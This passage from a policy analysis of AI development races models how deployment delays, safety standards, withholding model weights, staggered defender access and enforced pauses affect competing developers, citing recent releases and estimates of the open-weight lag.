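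The result changes again if developers can keep improving their models during the delay. Qi expects them to release better models later. But a developer could announce 0.19 years early, keep working and release after 0.38 years as before, and the delay would then achieve nothing. A delay longer than 0.38 years would have an effect, because nobody could release before it ended. A delay of 2.64 years would produce the same outcome as the minimum standard. Whether a delay works therefore depends on its length, on whether developers can announce an unfinished model, and on whether they must then stop improving it.

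The standard works only if the regulator can measure quality and knows how it affects harm. Qi notes that developers may also release earlier in countries without a standard.

If the standard applies to only one of the two developers, the other no longer risks being second and can wait until 2.40 years. The bound developer loses almost nothing, since following at 2.64 years is worth 0.214 to it, compared with 0.215 in the race. In this model, a binding promise by one developer is therefore enough to end the race, but it would not be enough with three developers, because the other two would still race each other.

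Qi reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that one company's restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals continued. That argument is stronger when there are several rivals, or when a rival would hurry even if it didn't fear being second.

### Who is delayed by private weights

Keeping an AI model's weights private gives less protection if others can soon get something equivalent elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) studies this for AI that can both attack and defend computer systems. In its model, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years, so withholding the weights delays defenders longer.

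After one year, 39 per cent of sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute. Publishing the weights would therefore help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also help casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, and nobody could recall the copies.

With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders access for about 1.7 years and then publish the weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions that Commey also tried, publishing immediately with safeguards was best in 44 per cent, early access for defenders in 31 per cent, keeping control in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. With other ranges of assumptions, the share for keeping control varied from 8 to 32 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and the inputs are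 illustrative, so a company cannot use the model to choose a policy.

Early access helps only if defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the early access lasts τ years, the chance of this is

[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

### How long a withheld capability stays scarce

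Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company judged the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. On 7 April 2026 it gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare before others had similar models. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Because Anthropic kept the weights private, it could still restrict or withdraw the model after releasing it.

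Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggest that others would have caught up within months. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), used general benchmark scores and found that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind and the best American one was about six months behind.

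The table applies Commey's formula to attackers who need four months, seven months or the baseline 1.05 years to find a substitute. Defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection, as in Commey's baseline.

| Attackers' average time to a substitute | Chance that nine weeks of early access works | Chance that a year works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28% | 45% |
| 7 months | 31% | 58% |
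| 1.05 years | 33% | 70% |

Over nine weeks, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'. The table probably understates what nine weeks achieved in Anthropic's case, because its general release kept safeguards in place and did not give attackers the weights.

The same gaps limit how long a developer can wait in the first example, where the threshold is 29 per cent. Assume that a rival deploys as soon as it catches up, and that its chance of catching up is the same in every month until it does. If it needs six months on average, the chance that it has deployed passes 29 per cent after about two months, which is the longest the developer can wait. If it needs three months on average, the limit is about one month.

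The gap between released models is only a rough guide to either period. Attackers may steal a model sooner, and another closed developer may already have an equivalent. People who have the weights may also be unable to use them. Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips.

### What coordination would have to achieve

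Leading developers have said they would prefer to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

The two-developer example shows how much enforcement may be necessary. With a loss of 200, a penalty for deploying early must be greater than

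4 + 36p,

where p is the chance that the rival deploys. If each developer is sure that the other will wait, any penalty above 4 is enough. If each is sure that the other will deploy, the penalty must exceed 40. Monitoring that makes developers trust each other can therefore replace much of the punishment, but it has to cover models that companies use internally as well as those they release.

The agreement must also include everyone who could deploy a similar system during the wait. If open-weight developers are three months behind and have not joined, they can end any pause longer than that by catching up and publishing their models.

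Developers also need to settle who will benefit once the wait is over. If the two in the example agree to split the gain equally no matter who deploys first, deploying now is worth 0 to each. Waiting is worth 36 if the other waits too, and 0 if the other deploys. Neither developer then has a reason to hurry, even without a penalty.

Two developers who decided jointly would count both their losses and compare 0 for deploying now with 72 for waiting. They would still overlook harm to people outside the agreement, unless a government made them pay for it or took part in the decision. The agreement must also let them deploy once they learn the system is safe. Otherwise, the lock-in probability will reduce the 72, as it does for a single decision-maker.
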